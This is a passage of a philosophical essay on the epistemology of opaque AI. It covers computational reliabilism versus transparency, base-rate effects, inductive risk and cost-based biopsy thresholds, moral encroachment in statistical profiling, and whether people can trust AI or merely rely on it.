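An early version of Durán's chapter *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) says that transparency would justify the belief that a suspect is a criminal, while computational reliabilism identifies the algorithm as unreliable. The published chapter says only that transparency "may" justify the belief. This caution is wise, because Durán attacks a weak definition of transparency, which requires only that we know how the network reached its output. Suppose somebody shows that it reached "criminal" by measuring the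 curve of the upper lip. That would satisfy the definition, but a sensible defender of transparency would also require a good reason for the conclusion, and lip curvature plainly isn't one. If an explanation had shown that the network was reacting to traces of a particular camera, everyone would have rejected the result at once. Seeing how a network reached its output is a good way to discover bad grounds, but establishing that a feature is good evidence requires knowing something about crime.

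Reliabilism has its own difficulty with this case. If a reliable algorithm is one whose outputs are mostly true, then the classifier was reliable on the photographs used to test it. Durán answers that it fails on the second type of indicator because it uses no theory or model of crime and is "just a bunch of data analysis". This criticism is fair, but Durán also says that Wu and Zhang would lack justification however accurate their algorithm was. That is not quite reliabilism, because it makes a connection to established science a separate requirement. A stricter reliabilist can use the simpler objection from Bowyer and colleagues that the tests never measured whether the classifier could recognise criminals, so nobody has shown that it does so reliably.

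### Mostly right, with alarms that are mostly wrong

Even an honest accuracy figure can be misleading about the outputs that people care about most. In the clinic with 50 melanomas among 1,000 moles, about a third of the flagged moles were melanomas. With a rarer condition the share is much worse. Suppose 1% of people have a disease, and a test is right about 90% of those who have it and 90% of those who don't. For 1,000 people the results are:

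| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test says yes | 9 | 99 | 108 |
| Test says no | 1 | 891 | 892 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The test is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, but only 9 of its 108 positive results (about 8%) are correct, compared with 891 of its 892 negative results. A doctor who ignored the test and told everyone they were healthy would be right 99% of the time, so overall accuracy means little when a condition is rare.

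Wu and Zhang did this calculation for their own classifier to calm their critics. They assumed that it flags 89% of criminals and 7% of other men, and they used China's crime rate, 0.36%, as the share of criminals. Of 100,000 men, it would flag about 320 of the 360 criminals and about 6,975 of the 99,640 others, so a flagged man would have a 4.39% chance of being a criminal. Wu and Zhang concluded that nobody should use the method in practice. The calculation is correct given these assumptions, but it favors the classifier by assuming that the 89% and 7% reflect differences in the men's faces rather than in the sources of their photographs.

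This matters for Durán and Formanek's formula, which depends on whether m is reliable but doesn't specify which of m's outputs to count. If the process is "believing the test result", it is right 90% of the time, and a patient who tests positive seems justified in believing that she is ill. But she isn't justified if the process is "believing a positive result", which is wrong more than nine times out of ten. She should use the second description, because she knows that her result was positive. A reliabilist can accept this, but it means that an accuracy figure alone doesn't justify anyone in believing a particular output.

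### Over which cases?

This trouble is an instance of what epistemologists call the generality problem. Every belief comes from a process that one can describe broadly or narrowly, and how reliable the process counts as being can depend greatly on the description.

Suppose the classifier that tells wolves from dogs by the snow calls every animal on snow a wolf and every other animal a dog. In a test set of 100 wolves and 100 dogs, 95 of the wolves and 5 of the dogs are standing on snow, so the classifier gets 190 of 200 pictures right, or 95%. In a city park in July, where there are only dogs, it is always right. Among sled dogs on snow, it is always wrong. Its accuracy depends on which animals it is shown and where, so a person with a husky in her snowy garden needs the figure for animals like hers.

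Always choosing the narrowest description doesn't solve the problem either. If the description covers only this one photograph, the process is either always right or always wrong. Outputs would then be justified exactly when they were true, so justification would no longer be different from truth.

Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, reports that for the philosopher Stefan Buijsman, the central issue is that one needs a method for fixing the range of cases before one can say how reliable a process is. Durán prefers William Alston's definition of reliability, on which a reliable instrument would usually give good results over "an appropriate range of cases", including cases that never come up. A lucky streak is therefore not enough to make a classifier reliable, even if it has a perfect record from being used only on dogs in July. But the definition doesn't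 specify which cases are appropriate.

Durán's article recommends attaching conditions to claims that a system is reliable. A face-recognition system may be reliable for uncovered faces but not for people in surgical masks, as many users discovered during the pandemic. The software for the Ariane 5 rocket needed a similar condition. Its engineers had reused a module that worked properly on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 had a higher horizontal velocity. The number representing that velocity became too large for the space the program had reserved for it, and the rocket self-destructed about 37 seconds after launch.

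Specifying conditions helps only if somebody knows which ones matter. Anyone can guess that a mask might confuse a face-recognition system. It is much less obvious that a classifier might need snow in a picture to recognize a wolf, and people who know only its test score have no reason to suspect this. They could find out by trying pictures without snow, if they thought of it, or by using a tool like LIME to see what the classifier responds to. So reliabilism doesn't require anyone to look inside the system, but looking inside may be the best way to find out which cases it handles reliably. I think this is the strongest reason not to treat the two accounts simply as rivals.

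### Rare disasters and hidden causes

Humphreys, who gave the standard definition of opacity, objected that an error count leaves out how bad the errors are. If the police use a face-matching program that is almost always right, and one day it places an innocent man at the scene of a murder, that error hardly changes the program's success rate. But Humphreys thinks a sufficiently outrageous error gives us grounds to stop considering the program reliable.

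Durán replies by separating random errors from systematic ones. If the error was random, users can keep their confidence in the system. To tell which kind it was, they should run the program at least twice under similar conditions. If the same outrageous error recurs, it is probably systematic, and they have to ask which reliability indicator was unsuitable, mistaken or missing. NarxCare, a system that flags patients for possible misuse of prescription drugs, wrongly flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions were in her name. Nobody had checked whether the system could distinguish a patient's drugs from her animals'.

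Rerunning is a weak test for many neural networks. Without deliberate randomness, the same photograph produces the same output every time, so nearly every error will look systematic. That is probably correct, but it means that Durán's provision for bad luck will rarely apply and the assessment will depend on tracing the cause. Durán quotes the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who says that when deep learning fails, "you don't have a clue about what went wrong". A hospital that finds a wrong diagnosis may therefore be unable to tell whether the error is isolated or the first of many like it.

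*Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* (Alvarado 2024) raises three challenges to the whole approach. One is opacity about errors. Another is to explain what confers reliability and how the warrant for one thing passes to another. A trained oncologist may be reliable, and so may a statistical method, but we need an argument to show that a program inherits their reliability. The third is that features inside a system are indispensable to its reliability, which the snow example supports. Durán can still say that a user is justified without knowing those features, but whoever vouches for the system will often need to know some of them.

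### Whether science can run on reliance

Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, doubts that even a system's high reliability is enough to justify belief in its output. Scientists depend on work by colleagues that they have neither the time nor the expertise to check. On a widely held view, this is acceptable only because they can trust those colleagues as people who can be honest or dishonest and are accountable for what they do. The same view covers instruments, since a biologist who doesn't understand her microscope can trust its designers, who do understand it.

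Nobody fully understands an essentially opaque AI system. Koskinen grants that Durán and Formanek describe well what scientists do with such systems. But in her view, their account explains only why scientists may rely on the systems, and leaves out the accountable person whom science needs. An image classifier, for example, may have made thousands of borderline decisions about how to sort the data, some involving values, and no one understands these decisions well enough to answer for them.

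Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, agrees that science needs trust between people but thinks that Koskinen asks too much of them, because human minds are opaque too. A neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a scan can cite plaques in the brain, her training and her excellent record. But she can't list everything that influenced her judgement, and some of it may have been irrelevant. If we could trust only people whose judgements were fully transparent, we couldn't trust any scientist.

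According to Peters, scientists can trust the developers of an opaque model if the model is accurate, experts have verified and validated it, scientists from the field have helped design and update it, the developers monitor and constrain it, and its explanations are understandable and faithful enough. Developers choose the training data, run the tests and correct the faults, so they can take responsibility for the model without knowing every detail of how it works. Koskinen's requirement would also give developers an excuse, since they could always say the model was opaque to them.

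Peters is right that full transparency is too high a standard. The comparison with the neuroradiologist is less convincing, though, because people have long experience of how doctors go wrong. A tired radiologist may miss a small shadow, but image classifiers have made mistakes that no radiologist would make. Koskinen describes a printed patch, designed by Tom Brown and colleagues, that made classifiers report a toaster whatever else was in front of the camera. Peters proposes combining many methods of checking which features a model uses and seeing whether they agree. That's sensible, but agreement is weaker evidence when the methods share a flaw. LIME and SHAP, two of the methods Peters recommends, both test a model on altered copies of an input, and Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built a classifier that could deceive both.

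### The person, the machine and the certifier

In *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, Schmidt and Blatt (2026) want to keep computational reliabilism but think that Durán and Formanek attribute reliability to the wrong thing. Somebody has to read and interpret a computer's output to form a belief from it, so the process that leads to her belief includes what happens in her mind.

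Schmidt and Blatt's example is a robot that helps the police explore buildings where there may be radioactive material. The screen shows "door, 100%". A newcomer concludes that there is certainly a door, while an engineer who knows the system's limits treats the message as a strong hint and looks again. Only the engineer is forming beliefs reliably, though both saw the same output. Misreading the robot's radiation map is more dangerous. The map is designed to detect radiation from solid objects, so an officer who doesn't know this could see a clean map of a contaminated laboratory and conclude that the room is safe. Schmidt and Blatt also argue that higher stakes require a higher rate of true beliefs.

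I think this clearly improves on the original formula. It also explains why a doctor who knows how rare the disease is can form a reliable belief from a positive result that misleads her patient.

Opacity makes reliability harder to establish. Most users can't judge the software, and many can't judge how well they understand it. Schmidt and Blatt therefore want certifiers that work to recognised standards, stay under expert scrutiny, and examine the system together with the training of its users. The developers would give them a "construction model", which lists the main components, the important design choices, the problems they expect and what they have done about them. So the certifier needs some transparency, but the police officer can believe the map without it because she has good reason to believe the certifier.

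Certifiers still have to choose which cases to test. A certificate based on one group of patients may be useless for another, and it may stop being valid without anyone noticing when the manufacturer retrains the model. Still, people already rely on certification for lifts and medicines, and it is hard to see what else could work for laypeople.

Schmidt and Blatt suggest that certifiers could borrow the methods of clinical trials. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of AI in breast screening with about 106,000 women in Sweden. In one group, radiologists used AI; in the other group, two radiologists read the mammograms without it. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and did not produce more false alarms. Earlier interim results showed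 that AI reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

The trial is good evidence for relying on a system without an explanation of its outputs. It compared what happened to the women, and its result doesn't depend on knowing how the network scores a mammogram. It also avoids some of the difficulties above, because the cancers were as rare as in ordinary screening and the trial tested radiologists and AI together, as Schmidt and Blatt ask.

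The evidence that AI reduces the number of cancers screening misses is weaker. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant, so it may be due to chance. If these are the missed cancers, and the two groups were about equal in size, the percentages imply that screening with AI found roughly 29% more cancers. Most of the improvement from 73.8% to 80.5% therefore comes from finding more cancers rather than from missing fewer. Some of the additional cancers may have been slow-growing ones that would never have made the woman ill, so finding them would not have helped her.

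A health service can reasonably conclude from the trial that radiologists with AI are at least as good as those without it at screening similar women. A radiologist looking at one flagged mammogram needs to know what share of flagged mammograms turn out to show cancer, which she can't work out from the 80.5% figure.

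## How the cost of mistakes sets the standard of evidence

A clinic may know exactly how often its model for assessing moles is right without knowing whether that is often enough. Whether it is seems to depend on what happens when the model is wrong. Philosophers of science have argued since the mid-twentieth century about whether scientists should consider the consequences of mistakes when deciding which claims to accept.

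Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that a scientist needs stronger evidence when a mistake would do more harm, and most of the debate goes back to this article. A company checking that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a poisonous ingredient needs to be much surer than a factory checking a batch of belt buckles for defects. Because nobody can accept a hypothesis without deciding that the evidence is strong enough, scientists make value judgments as scientists ("qua" means "as"), not only as parents or citizens.

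Rudner thought the usual arguments for this conclusion were weak. Everyone agreed that values influence which problems scientists choose, but his opponents could say that this choice comes before the science starts. They can't say the same about deciding that the evidence is sufficient. Statisticians make this decision openly when they choose a significance level. A researcher who tests at the 5% level accepts that, when there is no real effect, about one test in twenty will give a false positive. The data don't determine whether she should choose 5% or 1%.

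The philosopher Carl Hempel later named this problem inductive risk, the risk of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, extends it from the final conclusion to the choice of methods and the description and interpretation of data. Her examples come from studies of whether dioxin, a toxic chemical, causes cancer in laboratory animals. Like a clinic adjusting its model, a toxicologist has to trade false positives against false negatives unless she can run a better experiment, such as one with more animals.

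Douglas also argues that values can affect how much evidence a scientist should demand, but are not evidence themselves. If a ban on dioxin would ruin a company, that is no reason to think that dioxin is harmless.

### Whether scientists could just report probabilities

In 1956 Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists should supply probabilities rather than accept or reject hypotheses, and that the people who use the results should decide what to do. Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, retells Jeffrey's example of a polio vaccine that might contain live virus. A doctor wants to give it to a child and a vet wants to give it to a monkey. A single verdict of "safe" cannot suit both, because a mistake would be much worse for the child. If the scientist reports only the probability that the vaccine is free of live virus, the doctor and the vet can each weigh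 the risk for themselves. A mole model that displays 89% and leaves the decision to the dermatologist does roughly what Jeffrey wanted.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He wrote that a scientist who reports a probability of 89% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 89%, so she has made a value judgment after all. But a person can be fairly sure that it will rain without having accepted any further claim about how sure she is. *Inductive risk* (2022) similarly argues that a perfect scientist who reasons in probabilities need not make the kind of value judgments that would undermine value-free science, though in some cases she should.

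In practice, it is hard for scientists to supply only probabilities. Karaca quotes Daniel Steel's point that a probability depends on which data, background knowledge and models a scientist has accepted. The 89% comes from labelled photographs, and somebody decided that the labels were good enough. Douglas adds that the people who use a result rarely see such decisions, so they can't weigh the risks themselves. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele revives Rudner's conclusion partly by arguing that scientists may have to report their results in a form that forces a choice. For example, an adviser who may write only "likely" or "unlikely" has to decide where one ends and the other begins. Sterkenburg points out in *Values in Machine Learning* that even Jeffrey saw "great difficulties" in the view that scientists only supply probabilities.

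So Jeffrey's proposal doesn't remove value judgments from science, but it is still good advice for anyone who designs a diagnostic tool. Showing an 89% probability of melanoma, instead of just the label "melanoma", lets the doctor decide whether that probability is high enough to act on.

### From costs to a threshold

Suppose the model gives a mole a probability p of being a melanoma, and the dermatologist can either biopsy it or leave it alone. Let C(false positive) be the harm of a needless biopsy and C(false negative) the harm of a missed melanoma. Karaca describes tables of such harms, which usually assign zero to correct decisions.

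If she takes the biopsy, it is needless with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C(false positive). If she leaves the mole alone, the expected cost is p × C(false negative). The biopsy is the better choice when

(1 − p) × C(false positive) < p × C(false negative).

Adding p × C(false positive) to both sides and then dividing by the sum of the two costs gives p > t, where

t = C(false positive) / (C(false positive) + C(false negative)).

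The threshold t depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other. If both are equally bad, t is 1/2, so the doctor should take a biopsy when the probability of melanoma is above 50%. If a missed melanoma is 19 times as bad as a needless biopsy, t is 1/20, or 5%.

Now imagine a clinic where a calibrated model scores 1,000 moles and gives only three different scores:

| Model's score | Moles | Melanomas | Harmless |
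|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| 20% | 150 | 30 | 120 |
| 1% | 800 | 8 | 792 |
| Total | 1,000 | 78 | 922 |

With a 50% threshold, doctors take biopsies only from the 50 moles in the first row. With a 5% threshold, they also take them from the 150 in the second. If a needless biopsy counts as 1, the results are:

| | 50% threshold | 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Missed melanomas | 38 | 8 |
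| Needless biopsies | 10 | 130 |
| Total cost if a miss counts as 19 | 732 | 282 |
| Total cost if a miss counts as 1 | 48 | 138 |

Both columns use the same model and the same patients. Which threshold is better depends on how bad a missed melanoma is compared with a needless biopsy. The 50% threshold is more accurate, classifying 952 moles correctly compared with 862 at the 5% threshold, but it misses 30 more melanomas, so accuracy can't settle the choice. Karaca warns that accuracy is the wrong measure whenever one kind of error does more harm than the other.

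The clinic needs only a rough estimate of how bad a miss is compared with a needless biopsy. Taking biopsies from the 20% group catches 30 melanomas and leads to 120 needless biopsies, so it is worthwhile if a miss is more than 4 times as bad as a needless biopsy. For the 1% group, a miss would have to be more than 99 times as bad. Two doctors who put the figure at 5 and 90 disagree a lot about values but would treat every patient here the same way. If the scores were spread more evenly between 0 and 100%, they would disagree about many patients.

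The formula also depends on calibration. If 6% of the 800 low-scoring moles were really melanomas, a doctor using the 5% threshold would miss 48 melanomas because she trusted the 1% on the screen. Somebody also has to decide whose losses to count. The hospital pays for needless biopsies, while a missed melanoma mostly harms the patient, so the hospital may prefer a higher threshold than the patient would.

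### Whether values enter before the threshold

Karaca argues that values enter during training, before anyone chooses a threshold, so engineers can't build a neutral model and leave each clinic to decide how much each kind of error matters. Engineers can set the training procedure to count one kind of error more heavily than the other, which changes the model's weights. A bank that mostly worries about turning away good customers will get a different model from the same data than a bank that mostly worries about unpaid loans. Karaca does agree with Jeffrey that whether a finished model's answers match the labels in a test set is a question of fact, which the bank's attitude to risk doesn't affect.

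The bank's model in this example only accepts or rejects applicants, so somebody must decide how serious each kind of error is before it gives an answer. If a model outputs a calibrated probability, as in the imaginary clinic, people can decide this later. Training therefore doesn't always require this decision.

Choices about data and labels are harder to postpone. Sullivan's *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* discusses a study of racial bias in American police stops, in which the records gave each driver's race as the officer had perceived it. The researchers suggested asking the drivers instead, or having a third person judge from the licence photograph, and these methods might give different answers about bias. If the study wrongly found no bias, it could prevent necessary reforms. Similarly, when two pathologists disagree about a borderline mole, somebody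 has to choose its label, and someone who fears missed cancers may prefer "melanoma". Because engineers check calibration against the labels, even a perfectly calibrated model reflects this choice.

The philosopher Justin Biddle, whose account Sterkenburg summarises, finds that developers make value-laden choices at six stages of development. They choose the problem, the data, the balance between accuracy and explainability, a conception of fairness, the form of the output, and how much to disclose once the system is in use.

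In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, Johnson asks whether even a superhuman engineer with no selfish motives could build a value-free algorithm. Any set of data fits many general rules, so a learning system needs assumptions beyond the data. An engineer might try to use only "epistemic" values, such as accuracy and simplicity, which are supposed to help us find the truth. Drawing on the philosopher Helen Longino, Johnson doubts that anyone can separate these from social values.

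One of her examples is the sleeping pill Ambien, which US regulators approved in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women. The trials didn't account for average differences in metabolism between the sexes. Twenty years later, research showed that doctors had been prescribing women nearly twice as much as they should, and that many women still had enough of the drug in their bodies the next morning to make driving dangerous. Treating the male body as the standard case gave a simpler theory, but that simplicity wasn't neutral in a society that already favoured men.

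In December 2025, Sterkenburg replied that Johnson's argument moves too quickly from the gap in the evidence to social values, because engineers can often fill the gap with what they believe about the subject. For example, when Yann LeCun and his colleagues designed a neural network to read handwritten digits in 1989, they built in the assumption that a feature detector useful in one part of an image is probably useful in other parts too. They did this because they thought images really are like this, which is an epistemic reason. Some general learning methods also have a mathematical justification. If the set of possible models is limited enough and there is enough data from a stable source, the model with the fewest training errors will probably do nearly as well as the best model in the set.

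Sterkenburg concedes that other reasons always play a part too. LeCun's team trained the network on a smooth measure of error instead of counting mistakes because their training method needed one, which is a matter of convenience and not evidence about digits. Sterkenburg also leaves aside the argument from inductive risk, which he says philosophers generally consider the strongest argument that values are unavoidable.

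His distinction helps with the Ambien case. The assumption that men and women process the drug alike was false, and a critic could have challenged it on purely epistemic grounds. Social values may help explain why nobody corrected it for twenty years. Engineers who treat every assumption as equally value-laden may find it harder to notice that some are false.

### Higher stakes and opaque models

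Sullivan applies inductive risk to opacity. She asks how much people have to know about a model before they accept that it explains something about the world. She compares two image classifiers built in roughly the same way. One separates melanomas from harmless moles. The other, by Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski, was built to predict from photographs of faces whether people are gay or straight. Wang and Kosinski hoped it would support a theory that hormones before birth influence sexual orientation.

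A model that assesses moles and a model that infers sexual orientation from faces are about equally opaque, but Sullivan demands more external validation for the second. External validation is independent evidence that the patterns a model found reflect something real. Medicine already has plenty of evidence that a mole's appearance matters. A link between facial structure and sexual orientation is scientifically controversial, and people have used earlier theories about faces to justify racism and eugenics.

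The second model also needs more transparency, so that researchers can be sure they are right about how it decides. They examined it with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that contribute most to the output, and found that it relied heavily on superficial features such as make-up and hairstyle. Even if the model labels most of the photographs correctly, this gives little support to a theory about hormones and facial structure. Sullivan recognises that saliency maps can mislead. She thinks that researchers with a high-stakes model have to use a more reliable method of inspection even if it is expensive, while those with a model that reads handwritten digits may use the cheaper one.

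Her comparison does not isolate the effect of the stakes, because the theory about faces had much less support to begin with and would need more new evidence even if nobody could misuse it. Still, the risk of contributing to discrimination is a good reason to check for the make-up problem before announcing a result.

Sullivan's claim is about explanation and understanding, and she explicitly sets aside the question of when to use a model in practice. So computational reliabilism could still be right about that question. The Swedish trial can justify screening with an opaque system even if nobody learns anything new about breast cancer from it.

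### Acting on a probability and believing a diagnosis

The formula for t gives a threshold for acting, not for believing. The dermatologist can rightly biopsy a mole in the 20% group without believing that it is a melanoma. Rudner's word "accept" covers both believing and acting. Hardly anyone denies that the stakes affect how people should act, but the claim that they affect what people may believe, or what they know, is much more controversial.

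This stronger claim is called pragmatic encroachment. The standard examples are the bank cases, which Schmidt and Blatt retell. On Friday afternoon you drive to the bank to deposit a cheque, but the queues are long. You remember that the bank is open on Saturdays, so you go home and plan to come back the next day. The bank will in fact be open. In one version, missing the deposit would mean a small fine, and in the other it would be a disaster. Your memory is equally good in both, but many people are inclined to say that you know the bank will be open in the first version but not in the second. Defenders of pragmatic encroachment agree, and hold that the stakes affect whether you know.

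Schmidt and Blatt rely on this idea when they require a higher rate of true beliefs in cases where more is at stake. The rate must always be above half, and they add that separate limits may be needed for false positives, false negatives and different social groups. When more is at stake, a person who relies on the system should also be able to give better reasons for thinking it reliable. These requirements are conditional on accepting pragmatic encroachment, and Schmidt and Blatt do not calculate a required rate for any particular case.

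The formula for t can't simply supply a threshold for belief, because high stakes can make a belief harder to justify but don't justify believing something on weak evidence. If missing a melanoma is 19 times as bad as a needless biopsy, the dermatologist needs to be 95% sure that a mole is harmless before she leaves it alone. A defender of encroachment can plausibly say that she also needs to be 95% sure before she believes it is harmless. But the same ratio justifies a biopsy when the chance of melanoma is just above 5%, and nobody thinks she may then believe the mole is a melanoma.

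Purists deny that the stakes affect knowledge. They think that whether you know something depends only on things that bear on whether it is true, such as the quality of your memory and how often banks change their hours. If you know that the bank will be open, and a mistake would bring only a small fine, you would still know it if a mistake would bring disaster. But you should check in the second case, because even a tiny chance of disaster justifies a phone call. Purists can add that people may deny that you know because "I know it's open, but I'd better check" sounds odd.

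Pragmatic encroachment also implies, strangely, that people can lose knowledge just because a mistake would matter more. A dermatologist might know that a mole is harmless, then stop knowing it when she hears that the patient is about to spend a year at a polar station without a doctor, although she has forgotten nothing and learned nothing about the mole. Defenders answer that people should be able to act on what they know. If she still knows that the mole is harmless, it is hard to see why she should examine it again.

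In the clinic, the two sides mostly give the same advice, which is to check more carefully when more is at stake. Their disagreement matters more when the belief is about a person.

### Statistical profiling

In 1995 the historian John Hope Franklin, who was black, hosted a dinner at his club in Washington. A woman handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. If nearly all the other black men in the building were staff, the statistics supported her belief that he worked there. Even so, many people feel that she wronged him, and that the belief itself was part of the wrong.

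Rima Basu and Sarah Moss, whom Johnson cites, defend moral encroachment, the view that moral considerations affect whether a belief is justified or counts as knowledge. Basu argues that beliefs can wrong people even if nobody acts on them, so the risk of wronging someone can raise the amount of evidence that a belief about him requires. On Moss's account, when we form beliefs about a person, we often have a moral duty to keep in mind that he may be an exception to the statistics. As long as that possibility remains open, we don't know that he fits the pattern.

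Suppose a shop's camera system flags customers who resemble earlier shoplifters, and 80% of the people it flags do steal something. That figure is as well calibrated as the score in the first row of the clinic's table. According to moral encroachment, a doctor might still be justified in believing that one of those moles is a melanoma, while a guard is not justified in believing that a flagged customer is a thief. The doctor's belief, if false, may harm the patient, but the guard's would insult the customer.

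A purist can reply that the guard's belief is exactly as well supported as the doctor's, and that the guard does wrong in how he treats the customer. The woman at the club could also have looked for better evidence, for instance by asking Franklin whether he worked there. Johnson notes that several philosophers see a conflict between reliability and justice here. Accurate statistics about a society shaped by injustice will reflect that injustice, and a person who refuses to form beliefs from them may be ignoring real evidence.

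There is also an explanation that doesn't involve morality. Many philosophers deny that the owner of a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning knows before the draw that it will lose. If bare statistics never give knowledge about a single case, the guard doesn't know that the customer is a thief. But the dermatologist with an opaque model would then be in the same position, since the 80% on her screen is also a statistic about similar cases.

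### The case for value-free thresholds

Uygun Tunc and Tunc (2025), in *Inductive Risks and Evidential Thresholds*, defend thresholds that do not depend on social values. Their opponents say that purely epistemic considerations can't set a threshold without being arbitrary, so social values must set it. Uygun Tunc and Tunc answer that arbitrariness is a problem for anyone who thinks knowledge doesn't require certainty, and that social values do not solve it. Explaining why a miss should count 19 times as much, rather than 15 or 30, is as hard as explaining why a scientist should demand 95% confidence rather than 94%. Using social values also has epistemic drawbacks.

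They prefer a reliabilist approach, which judges methods by how well they control errors across a whole scientific community in the long run. Thresholds may then be a little vague, but epistemic considerations are often enough to manage the vagueness. Hoyningen-Huene defends objectivity differently in *Objectivity, Value-Free Science, and Inductive Risk*. He allows value judgments about inductive risk but argues that they don't threaten objectivity, because they don't lower the thresholds that science sets for it.

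A fixed standard makes sense for published research. People with different aims read the same paper, and they can interpret it more easily if the researchers did not adjust the standard to suit their own view of the consequences. This is close to Jeffrey's reason for giving the doctor and the vet the same probability.

It works less well for a device that must recommend for or against a biopsy. Long-run error control can show that the 50% threshold misses 38 melanomas and the 5% threshold misses 8, but not whether avoiding 30 misses is worth 120 more needless biopsies. The charge of arbitrariness is also weaker here, because counting a missed melanoma as anywhere from 4 to 99 times as bad as a needless biopsy leads to the same biopsies. A manufacturer who leaves the threshold at 50% has in effect decided that a missed melanoma is no worse than a needless biopsy, which few patients would accept.

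## Trust in AI and mere reliance on it

A dermatologist who uses a model with the manufacturer's threshold depends on the model and on the strangers who decided how bad it is to miss a melanoma. She would probably say she trusts the model. *Caveat usor* (2023) divides philosophers into "trust enthusiasts", who want developers to build trustworthy AI so that people can trust it, and "trust sceptics", who hold that we can trust only people and can merely rely on machines.

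Both sides agree that to rely on something is to act on the assumption that it will do a certain thing. We rely on seat belts, tides and bus drivers, and we can do so nervously. Someone who runs across a shaky bridge to escape a tiger relies on the bridge but may not trust it.

### Betrayal and disappointment

Most of the debate goes back to Annette Baier's 1986 article "Trust and Antitrust". Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, retells her best-known example. Immanuel Kant supposedly took his daily walk so punctually that the people of Königsberg could plan their day around it. If he had slept in one afternoon, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them, because he had never agreed to keep time for them. They relied on him without trusting him, so people can merely rely on a person.

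Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) uses a case from Nancy Potter in which a sexist employer treats the women on his staff decently only because he fears legal trouble. Women who know this can rely on him. If he starts to behave badly, he will disappoint them, but he can't betray them because they never trusted him.

Trust therefore seems to be reliance plus an "extra factor" (Durán and Pozzi 2025, *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*). For Baier, this factor is goodwill. She defined trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will" (quoted in Ferrario 2025, *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*). Richard Holton objected that a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting her.

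Karen Jones adds that trusting someone involves expecting her to be responsive to being counted on. If I trust a friend with a secret, I expect her to keep it because she knows I am counting on her. This helps explain why trust is useful, since trusting a person, unlike relying on a lift, can give her a reason to do what she is trusted to do.

On Katherine Hawley's account, I trust someone when I rely on her to meet a commitment she has, and I distrust her when I think she has the commitment but don't rely on her to meet it. I neither trust nor distrust my doctor to repair my car, because she has no commitment to do so. Likewise, Kant's neighbours, who set their clocks by his daily walks, would have had no complaint against him if he had been late, because he had made no commitment to them to be on time.

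### Ryan's argument against trusting AI

Ryan combines several of these ideas into an argument that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it:

1. To trust someone to do something, we must have confidence that she will do it, think her competent, and be vulnerable if she fails. Our relations with AI can meet all these conditions.
2. These conditions only amount to reliance. Trust also requires that the trusted party could betray us, and that we expect it to act from the right kind of motive.
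3. The right motive is either goodwill towards us or a moral commitment to us.
4. Goodwill requires feelings, which AI does not have.
5. A moral commitment requires someone whom we can properly blame for breaking it, and we can't properly blame an AI system.
6. So we can't trust AI.

Ryan adds that something can be trustworthy only if people are able to trust it, so it is a mistake to talk of "trustworthy AI". Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023) explain in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* that philosophers who argue this way think neither "trustworthy" nor "untrustworthy" applies to AI, just as numbers have no colours.

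Ryan's argument depends mostly on the second step. He defends it partly with Onora O'Neill's point that people sometimes trust those with a poor record. Former enemies sign peace treaties, for example, which would make little sense if trust were only a prediction from past behaviour. Ryan also uses a case from Herman Tavani, who imagines a robot chauffeur that will not drive through a red light even though his wife urgently needs to reach hospital. Tavani feels let down, but he admits that it would be unfair to accuse the robot of betrayal, because its programming left it no choice.

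The fourth step is the most outdated. Ryan restricts the argument to "narrow" AI, built for specific tasks, and describes such systems as giving pre-programmed responses. Today's language models are neither narrow nor programmed in that way. But the step requires only that a system doesn't care whether it lets anyone down, and most of Ryan's opponents grant this and attack other parts of the argument.

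### Accounts on which people can trust AI

In 2020 Andrea Ferrario, Michele Loi and Eleonora Viganò proposed that a person has "simple trust" in a system when she is willing to rely on it for some goal and plans to do so without seeking further information about whether it can achieve that goal. On their account, trust doesn't require the trusted party to have any particular motive. Suppose the dermatologist spends her first six months comparing the model's scores with laboratory results, merely relying on it during that time. When she has seen enough and stops comparing, she starts to trust it. If she also believes that she is justified in stopping, her trust is "reflective".

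C. Thi Nguyen describes trust as an unquestioning attitude. A climber who trusts her rope accepts at once that it will hold and tends to brush aside doubts about it. On this view, we can trust even the ground under our feet.

Both accounts are hard to apply to trust in people. They imply that the citizens of Königsberg would trust Kant if they stopped checking whether he was on time, which Baier denied. Viehoff also cites cases from Emma Gordon in which someone seems to trust a person while monitoring her. A hospital can trust a surgeon and still keep a record of her results.

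Ferrario now treats trust in AI as a quantity. On this view, people should first of all rely on AI appropriately, and trust measures how efficiently they do so. If two doctors get equally good results from a model, but one rechecks every picture and the other checks one in fifty, the second trusts it more. All reliance involves some trust, so nobody has to decide whether a doctor trusts the model or merely relies on it. Researchers could measure trust in this sense, which would be useful because Ferrario finds that experiments on trust in AI have not produced consistent evidence. But this definition leaves out betrayal, which was Baier's reason for distinguishing trust from reliance.

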